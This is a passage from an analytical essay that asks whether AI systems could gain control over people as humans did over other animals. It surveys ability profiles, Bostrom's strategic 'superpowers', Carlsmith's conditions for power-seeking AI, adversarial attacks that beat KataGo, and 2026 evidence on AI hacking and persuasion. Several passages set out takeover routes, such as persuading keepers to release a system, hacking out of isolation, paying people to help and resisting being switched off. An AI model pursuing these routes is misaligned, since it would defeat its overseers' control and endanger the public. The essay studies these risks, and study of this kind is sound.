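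Direct attempts to find the cognitive difference have also failed. Laboratory work had suggested that the modern human version of a gene called *TKTL1* greatly increases the production of neurons in the frontal lobe. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, searched the genetic data of about 450,000 British volunteers and found 62 who carry the older version that Neanderthals had. Brain scans were available for five unrelated carriers, and their frontal lobes looked ordinary. Of nine men in the study who had only the older version, four had degrees. Samples this small can rule out a large effect but not a modest one, and one gene is a tiny part of the difference between Neanderthals and modern humans. Cottier (2026), in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, reports a separate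 analysis of skulls, which concluded that the two groups' ranges of intelligence largely overlapped.

The Neanderthals therefore provide little support for the idea that the cleverer species wins. They had large brains, hunted skillfully and made technology that was difficult to produce, but they still disappeared as a separate population. Modern humans may have had a mental edge, but researchers have not yet found one large enough to explain the outcome.

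### Mice, moths and the idea of a threshold

Among other animals, greater intelligence does not seem to generally bring control over less intelligent species. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not appear to dominate them in any sense.

Even humans have only limited control over small, fast-breeding animals such as mice and moths. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a fairer comparison between chimpanzees and leopards, which are both large, slow-breeding animals that live in the same forests. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to prevent this. Carlsmith considers the chimpanzee comparison far from conclusive but values it as an intuition pump, an example that makes a conclusion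 easier to grasp without proving it.

The usual answer is that a species gains control over others only when its intelligence passes some threshold. Below it, extra intelligence helps an animal find food or avoid danger but does not let it decide what happens to other species. Humans have crossed the threshold, but chimpanzees, elephants and ravens have not. Contributors to the same discussion suggest several candidates for the threshold, including language, the accumulation of knowledge, weapons better than teeth and claws, and the ability to build shelters and store food.

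A threshold would explain the counterexamples, but the idea is suspiciously convenient. Only one species has gained this kind of control, so almost any trait unique to humans can be called the threshold afterwards. Some kinds of evidence would make the idea an actual explanation.

One is timing. If a change in the brain was the threshold, human power should have risen soon after the change and stayed high. The record does not fit this neatly. *The acheulean handaxe* discusses the proposal that an "upgrade" to the brain about 100,000 years ago produced modern behaviour. Such an upgrade could explain why signs of that behaviour appear at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, but not why they vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later. The writer David Chapman, quoted in the online discussion, goes further, saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees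 for hundreds of thousands of years and that empowering technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. That date is too late, since large mammals began dying out in great numbers about 50,000 years ago, partly because of people. But even this was long after *Homo sapiens* first appeared.

A mechanism that turns a small difference into a large one would also be evidence, and culture is a plausible candidate because inventions can be combined. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* mathematically models separate populations that invent things, meet and combine their inventions, some of which then allow the population to grow. In the model, small changes in population size have disproportionate effects on how much culture a population has. Human power could have risen steeply in this way while human brains hardly changed.

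The best evidence for the threshold would be a second lineage that began to accumulate knowledge and then gained control of its surroundings, but there is none. Cumulative culture is still the best candidate because it has a known mechanism and is the ability in which other animals fall furthest short. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if "cognitive abilities" include the ability to learn from others and build on what they knew, but doubtful if the phrase means only how well an individual solves problems.

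### What each explanation implies for AI

Individual intelligence has the weakest support of the explanations for human dominance, but most versions of the gorilla comparison seem to rely on it. If that explanation is right, the machine to worry about is a single system that reasons better than any person, and high scores on difficult reasoning tests would be a natural warning sign.

If culture explains human dominance, a single clever machine would matter less than a large number of systems that copy, share and store what they learn, even if none of them were cleverer than a good human expert. Without access to records, tools and other people's knowledge, the single machine might be as helpless as the explorers Burke and Wills were in the Australian outback.

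Sceptics can take this as reassuring. Accumulating knowledge may be a step that a species takes only once, and humans have already taken it. A machine that accumulated knowledge faster would be ahead of people only in degree, whereas chimpanzees hardly accumulate it at all. Current language models also got most of their knowledge from human writing. As one contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out, someone with the computers and code to train such a model in 1950 might have got little out of it, because there was no internet to train it on. On this view, AI systems are new participants in human culture who speed up the accumulation of knowledge, while people still supply the experiments, materials and purposes.

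The same facts also give reason for worry. Humans may have only a crude version of the ability that made them powerful. They pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, take decades to train an expert and lose much of that expertise when the expert dies, whereas software can be copied in moments. Participants in the paper-plane experiment may not have benefited from extra designs because human memory is limited, and machines need not share that limit. Machines also might not need to cross a new cognitive threshold. Farmers displaced Europe's hunter-gatherers through accumulated technique and greater numbers, although both groups had the same kind of brain.

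If AI systems add new knowledge to a stock that people can read, check and use, human abilities will grow along with theirs. But people could fall behind in accumulating knowledge, the ability that put them ahead of other animals, if the systems build up techniques that only other AI systems can follow.

If cooperation explains human dominance, then it matters who AI systems work with. A sceptic can point out that AI systems belong to rival companies and governments and mostly work for people, so they are not a separate group as humans are from gorillas. But human institutions allow strangers to cooperate without knowing or liking each other. Unlike gorillas, an AI system with money and an internet connection could pay people to work for it, even if they didn't share its goals or know what they were.

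## What it means for AI to be smarter in specific ways

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI systems will exceed humans in the abilities that gave humans control over other species. To judge this premise, we need a way to compare AI abilities with human ones. The usual phrase, "smarter than humans", is too vague for systems that can solve problems no mathematician could and still fail at many ordinary freelance jobs.

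### Ability profiles

An *ability profile* lists a system's skill level in each kind of task, or domain. The table below gives invented profiles for two AI systems, with each skill scored from 0 to 10.

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 | 5 |
| Programming | 8 | 5 |
| Planning a long project | 4 | 7 |
| Understanding people | 3 | 8 |

Neither system is plainly smarter. If all four domains count equally, B wins 25 to 24. If mathematics counts double, A wins 33 to 30. A research institute and a hospital could reasonably choose different weights and so prefer different systems.

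The weights stop mattering only when one system is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. If an upgrade raised B to 9 in mathematics and 8 in programming, B would equal A in those two domains and lead in the others. A system's overall score is w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where each s is its score in a domain and each w is that domain's weight. Since none of B's scores would be lower than A's, B's total could not be lower either, as long as no weight is negative.

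The way abilities are divided can also change their weights unnoticed. If two test-takers score 9 and 5 in both algebra and geometry, scoring those subjects separately has the same effect as counting mathematics twice. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this problem has no neutral solution, because there are countless possible goals and environments and any way of sorting and weighing them is arbitrary. For any formula that produces a single intelligence score, someone could write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

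In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes that if intelligence means average performance across all possible problems, AI was arguably already smarter than any human. But that average gives great weight to problems nobody has any reason to solve.

OpenAI has used a very different weighting, defining AGI by whether a system outperforms humans at most "economically valuable work". This gives little weight to unpaid activities, such as looking after a sick relative. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues criticise this definition for reducing social and scientific questions to economic ones. They argue that people disagree about what AGI means partly because they disagree about what is valuable, so more careful measurement would not settle the matter.

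### The choice of human standard

Whether an AI system is better than humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose the median adult scores 1 on the table's programming scale, the best programmer in the world scores 7, and a team of good programmers with testing software scores 9. System A, which scores 8, would be far better than the median adult and somewhat better than the best programmer, but worse than the team.

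A system is therefore *superhuman in a domain* only relative to a stated human standard, and the right standard depends on the question. An employer who wants to automate a job would compare the system with the people who do that job now. For premise 4, the claim that superior abilities bring control, the most relevant standard is usually a team with tools. An AI system that tried to take control would face governments and companies full of specialists, with computers and probably other AI systems to help them.

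Matching the best person in each of many domains is a demanding standard, because the best mathematician and the best negotiator are different people. A system that only equalled the best human in each of a hundred domains would have a combination of abilities no human has ever had. Yampolskiy similarly argues that a system combining the abilities of all the separate AI programs that existed in 2020 would, on average, have outperformed any individual human, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

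### Human-level AI and superintelligence

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no general intelligence. A system with human-level general intelligence does not have to be superhuman at anything, whereas a superintelligence would be superhuman at almost everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, argue that a machine could become extremely capable without ever having a profile of abilities like a person's. They reject the common picture of AI progressing from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence.

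Yampolskiy illustrates how odd a truly human-level machine would be by imagining a company that announces one. A customer asks the machine to multiply 317 by 913 and memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and the company explains that most people would too. No developer would want to build this machine, since computers have been good at arithmetic and memory from the beginning. Schneider makes the same point about chatbots, which would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to match a normal human. Schneider warns that anyone who expects machines to act just like people before they become superintelligent might be surprised.

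Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills "strange intelligence". They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems work differently from human brains. This prediction about technology doesn't follow from the observation that intelligence has many dimensions. A system could have a very strange mix of skills and still outperform people in every domain they care about.

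### Kelly's objection and Russell's reply

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the website The Technium, *Wired* magazine's founding editor Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are modest.

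Kelly accepts that AI systems will surpass people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". Kelly compares AI systems to physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly attributes this to engineering trade-offs, because a device that does everything will do each thing worse than a device built for that purpose, and expects the same of minds.

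In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replied to Kelly that a machine might exceed people in all the relevant dimensions, and then even Kelly would have to call it smarter. But Russell does not think his reply depends on that assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it.

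The evidence about chimpanzee memory is weaker than Russell suggests. It comes largely from a young chimpanzee named Ayumu, who could recall the positions of numerals that flashed briefly on a screen. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that people who practised the task could match Ayumu's accuracy. But Russell's argument does not depend on this example. Kelly's squirrel would work as well, because squirrels have a better memory for acorns than people do, yet people still decide whether to cut down the trees.

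Russell's reply shows that one group can dominate another without leading in every dimension, so the lack of an overall ranking does not prevent domination. But it does not show that leading in some dimensions is enough to dominate. The chimpanzee in Russell's example and a calculator are each superhuman in one domain, and neither gains control from it, although Russell lists the calculator argument among those that "hardly merit refutation".

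### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a September 2023 conference how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Vallor accepts that a machine can have superhuman speed or accuracy, but argues that this does not make it more than human. In Vallor's view, calling the whole machine superhuman encourages people to think of themselves as slow calculators and to undervalue their own judgement and autonomy.

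Calling an AI system "superhuman" without naming a domain suggests the kind of overall ranking that Vallor and Kelly both reject. This is a good reason to name the domain every time. "Superhuman at Go", for example, describes a program's results against human players and implies nothing about empathy or moral worth.

The objection is a weaker reason to doubt the danger. Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting powerful but unreliable AI systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that governments need to control them better. A system with no inner life could still plan better than people, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without enjoying the game.

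### AI abilities in late 2026

AI's clearest successes in 2026 were in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, followed in November and was also made with AI.

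Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. The same model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. These results count against Kelly's claim about trade-offs because a single general-purpose model produced all of them.

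Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve some of these problems, so on those AI has passed even the strictest human standard. But a list of solved problems shows only a system's best work, not how many other problems it tried and failed to solve.

Humanity's Last Exam tests a much broader range of academic knowledge and reasoning, with difficult questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best score was 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 53%, and Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, reached 74.2% in November 2026.

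Such scores reflect a model's refusals as well as its ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the exam's questions. On other tests, its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. The comparison with humans also depends on whether the standard is one expert or many. A single expert would probably do badly on the exam as a whole, because most questions are outside any one person's field, but a large enough group of experts, each answering questions in their own subject, should do very well.

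*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

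A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is very fast, but the best system still fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects. Each professional is a specialist, however, and few people could complete an architectural design, an animated film and a data analysis to a paying client's satisfaction. The median adult would probably score well below 41.3%, so Fable 5.2 is probably better than the median adult across these projects as a whole, though still worse than the relevant professional on most of them.

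AI systems have done much worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers felt strongly about their preference and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

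The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77% by checking which proposal in each pair scored higher with researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original raters. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. For *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

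The test is small, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. One online commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

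*TASTE* also uses the researchers' own preferences as the correct answers, so if a model judged a proposal more accurately than the researchers did, its answer would count as wrong. The test can therefore show that models have not yet matched human judgement, but not that they have surpassed it.

The way developers train AI systems probably explains the contrast with mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A computer can check a model's formal proofs thousands of times a day, and developers can use the results to train it. Nobody can do the same for research proposals, whose value may become clear only years later. Hard-to-measure abilities still improve, though more slowly. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges,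 have risen sharply.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes unevenness on a smaller scale in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A person who can solve one kind of problem can usually solve similar ones, but it is much less safe to assume this of AI. Mitchell describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect how many kiwis he has, but all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals.

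Mitchell adds that a test designed for people can mislead when a machine takes it. Bar exams, for instance, are designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet. A high score may predict how well a person will practise law but not how well a language model will. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the reverse mistake is just as common. People see an AI system make a ridiculous error and conclude that it can't be intelligent, though they don't conclude this about humans who are fooled by optical illusions.

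### Hidden weaknesses in Go programs

A system can also have serious weaknesses within a domain where it is superhuman. The best-known case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of games, even at settings that made KataGo superhuman.

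The attacking program was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and lost a large number of stones at once. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

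KataGo can beat ordinary amateurs, who can beat the attacking program, which can beat KataGo. These three players can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, so the problem of ranking arises even within one domain. An ability profile would have to average KataGo's results over many opponents, which would hide the fact that it nearly always loses to the attacking program.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from these attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The attackers won 91% of games against the retrained KataGo, 81% against a version trained through nine rounds against successive attackers, and 78% against a program built on a different type of neural network. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on surrounding a ring of stones.

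These results are surprising because Go should be an easy case. The rules are simple and fixed, and Go programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. General-purpose AI systems face far more varied situations, so they very likely have comparable gaps.

A weaker player who knows the right trick can defeat a much stronger one, which might give people some hope. But the researchers found the trick by training a program on a huge number of practice games against KataGo, which could not change its strategy between games. People in conflict with a capable AI system might get few attempts, and the system might also be looking for weaknesses in their defences. The same gaps would also make AI systems less reliable when they work for people, because a system with an excellent average record could fail badly whenever someone found the right input.

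### How many abilities are enough

In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, Pachocki argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people in everything; it "just needs to surpass enough of" the human capabilities. Yampolskiy made a similar claim in 2020, that superiority in "a few strategic domains" would make an AI dangerous. Pachocki's claim carries more weight as a description of current systems, because Pachocki directs research on some of the most capable ones. Pachocki also says that machine intelligence is now starting to exceed human intelligence "in transformative ways".

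If Pachocki is right, an AI's weakness in one area does not show that it is safe. A system that chose research proposals at random could still be dangerous if it were good enough at breaking into computers. Pachocki adds that as AI passes people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Testers can compare a weak system with a person, but they have no human equivalent for a system that is far ahead of people in some domains and behind in others.

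*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, adds that an AI system might only need to be good enough at AI research to make itself better at everything, because it could use that ability to repair its other weaknesses. On this view, a profile of a system's current abilities can't be used to predict how long its weaknesses will last. Other animals have no comparable way to improve their own minds, so a chimpanzee's weaknesses are much more stable than a machine's might be.

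The word "enough" makes Pachocki's claim hard to assess, because Pachocki does not say how many abilities are needed or how to count them. A system could surpass humans at a thousand board games without gaining any control over people, while a large lead in hacking or persuasion might matter a great deal. Counting the domains in which AI is ahead therefore does not test the claim.

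## Which abilities give power over others

Premise 3 matters only if AI systems surpass humans in *strategic abilities*, which are abilities that, at a high level, give their holder significant power over others. Arithmetic is not one of them, since a pocket calculator is better at it than any human but has no power over anyone.

General test scores are a poor guide to which abilities give power over others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. People's IQ scores are informative because they correlate with success at school and in demanding jobs, but nobody knows whether a machine's would. The AI might consist of special-purpose programs that solve IQ questions extremely well and do little else. Bostrom therefore starts from the tasks that would matter to a system trying to gain power and asks which skills each one needs.

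### Bostrom's six abilities

| Ability | Skills involved | How it could bring power |
|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | AI programming and research | The system makes itself better at everything else |
| Strategy | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | It reaches distant goals and overcomes intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | It recruits helpers, talks its keepers into releasing it and sways governments |
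| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | It steals money and computing power, or takes over infrastructure |
| Technological research | Designing advanced technology | It develops weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | It earns money to buy influence, services and hardware |

According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, he calls these abilities "superpowers" only when a system substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any living person would not qualify if the world's security teams, working together, could still keep it out.

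How much ability an AI system would need to gain power over people depends on their own abilities, because they would resist. A system with no opponents would need only some minimum level of ability, since it could take its time acquiring whatever it lacked. In a conflict, its lead over the other side matters much more.

Bostrom singles out the ability to improve intelligence because a system could use it to gain the other five. A system that was good enough at strategy might also gain the others, for example by getting its developers to concentrate their research on improving it. Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have some of these abilities for long without the rest. A specialised engineering AI might design revolutionary machines and be hopeless at everything else. But it might need much broader skills to understand what its users wanted, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

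In a review quoted in the reading group's notes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens the relation between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. A list of strategic abilities partly answers this objection by specifying what elephants lack, such as the ability to develop weapons or recruit mice to work for them.

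Even an ability on the list might bring less power than it seems to. Wealth, for example, brings power only while other people honour it. One participant in the reading group worried about an AI so good at trading shares that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before tolerating that, and would make anyone who wanted shares sign for them in person.

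### Carlsmith's three conditions

A strategic ability may not give power to the system that has it. A program that was excellent at finding security flaws, but looked for them only when asked, would make its users more powerful. Carlsmith combines strategic ability with two further conditions to identify systems that might compete with people for control.

1. *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
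2. *Agentic planning.* The system makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
3. *Strategic awareness.* That model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Carlsmith's tasks are much like Bostrom's, but the threshold is far lower because a system has to outperform the best humans rather than the whole of civilisation. Carlsmith deliberately set it low, and accepts that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even collectively. He doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The list of tasks can also change, since hacking gave no one power before computers existed.

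The planning condition excludes thermostats and forest fires, which affect the world without planning. It also excludes a language model that writes a business plan because someone asked for one, unless the model is choosing its words to advance an objective of its own. To meet the third condition, a system would have to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and use those predictions when it made plans.

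Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking agent would actively try to defeat people's efforts to stop it.

Three existing kinds of system show how the conditions work.

| System | Advanced capability | Planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | Yes | No |
| Protein-structure model | In part | No | No |
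| Hacking agent | Probably | Yes | Possibly |

A chess program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero is far better than any human player, and Carlsmith counts it as a planner because it chooses moves by looking ahead. But winning at chess brings little power, and the program models only the game, so it cannot plan to stop someone from unplugging it.

A protein-structure model predicts the shape a protein will fold into, which can save biologists months of laboratory work. This is one step in scientific research, so the model partly meets the first condition. However, it has no objectives in the world, and Carlsmith uses the similar task of classifying proteins as an example of work that seems to need neither planning nor strategic awareness. The drug company or government that uses the predictions gains the power.

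A hacking agent is a language model with access to software tools and an instruction to break into a network. It plans, because it has to decide where to look, keep track of what it has found and change its approach when something fails. A modern language model has also learned a lot about money, computers and people from its training text, and can discuss what would happen if someone switched it off. It is much harder to establish whether it uses that knowledge in its own plans, so the last entry in the table is only "possibly".

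Developers might prefer to build systems that don't meet all three conditions. Carlsmith points out that specialised systems are often more useful, and that companies might also choose them for safety reasons. But several specialised systems working together might plan even if none of them did alone.

### Whether a few abilities are enough

Yampolskiy claims that an AI needs to surpass humans in only a few strategic domains to be dangerous, but he does not list the domains or argue for "a few". A takeover scenario that Bostrom borrows from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the claim some support. In it, an AI invents a powerful new technology and persuades an unsuspecting person to help build it. Only the invention requires superhuman ability, since swindlers already talk people into foolish things every day and a human thought up the whole plan.

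Competence still matters in abilities where a system does not excel, because one serious weakness can spoil a plan. Suppose taking control requires four steps, each using a different ability, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the others. The overall chance of success is then the four chances multiplied together. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at three of the steps and 10% of the time at the fourth has an overall chance of just under 10%. Making it perfect at the three strong steps would raise this only to 10%, but raising the weakest step to 50% would bring it to about 49%.

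The calculation assumes that each step can be done in only one way, but the abilities Bostrom describes can often substitute for each other. A system confined to an isolated computer might hack its way out or persuade someone to release it, and a system that could do neither might later earn enough to pay for help. Yampolskiy's claim becomes more plausible the more ways a system has to compensate for a weakness.

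The claim is also easier to accept for danger than for dominance. A system that was superhuman only at hacking could shut down hospitals and power stations, and people might die, but that would not let it decide what happened to humanity afterwards.

### Hacking

An attacker needs to find a weakness in a piece of software and then work out how to exploit it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined both skills in Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected organisations. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

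The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. In May 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software, so the rise might reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that the model was perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at this.

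The next jump came within months. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI counts a model's ability as critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its assessment on preliminary tests and expert judgement, and did not conclude that Astra had reached this level.

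Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs simulated attacks on practice networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

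These results came about eight months apart. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster rate. It was not yet clear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

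Real attacks have changed less dramatically. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was worried that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale, but he said in early November that the danger arose "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

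Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no capability they couldn't have had otherwise. Then, on 1 December, the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

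The two assessments are compatible. The attacks in November relied largely on cheap open models and illegally resold access, whereas AISI tested the strongest models with their safeguards off. Current criminal use may therefore be a poor guide to what the best systems can do. Defenders benefit from the same ability. Martin notes that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

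Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and expects AI agents to be able to enter all but the most secure infrastructure. The models' superhuman speed is already hard to dispute. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. AISI's results show that the models can break into a difficult practice network, but not that they can do it better than the best human team. A practice network also has no staff who could notice the attack and permanently change the defences.

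### Persuasion

Researchers have measured persuasion by having people talk to an AI and checking whether their opinions change. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes, against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political leaning.

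With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it did about as well as people. The human participants had no special training in debate, so the study shows that an old model could beat a typical person under certain conditions, but not that it could beat a good politician or salesperson.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 different models. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect, which casts some doubt on how much the personal facts mattered in the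 GPT-4 study. The most persuasive method was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the models that persuaded best also tended to make more false ones.

Opinions on an unfamiliar policy are probably easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations about real elections. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

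Those are large effects for a short conversation, but all the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A campaign would first have to get people to talk to its AI, and rival campaigns could use the same technology. The models tested are also more than a year old. Newer ones are unlikely to be worse, but these experiments don't measure how much better they are. AI's largest advantage may be scale, since a single system can hold a million conversations at once.

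None of these studies tested the kind of persuasion in Bostrom's table, such as convincing a guard to release a dangerous system. Changing a person's rating of a tax policy by a few points is very different from getting them to betray their employer.

### AI research

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of what a system would need to improve AI. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks, in which it designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill did not decide the outcome. They compared the model with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and found that Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently.

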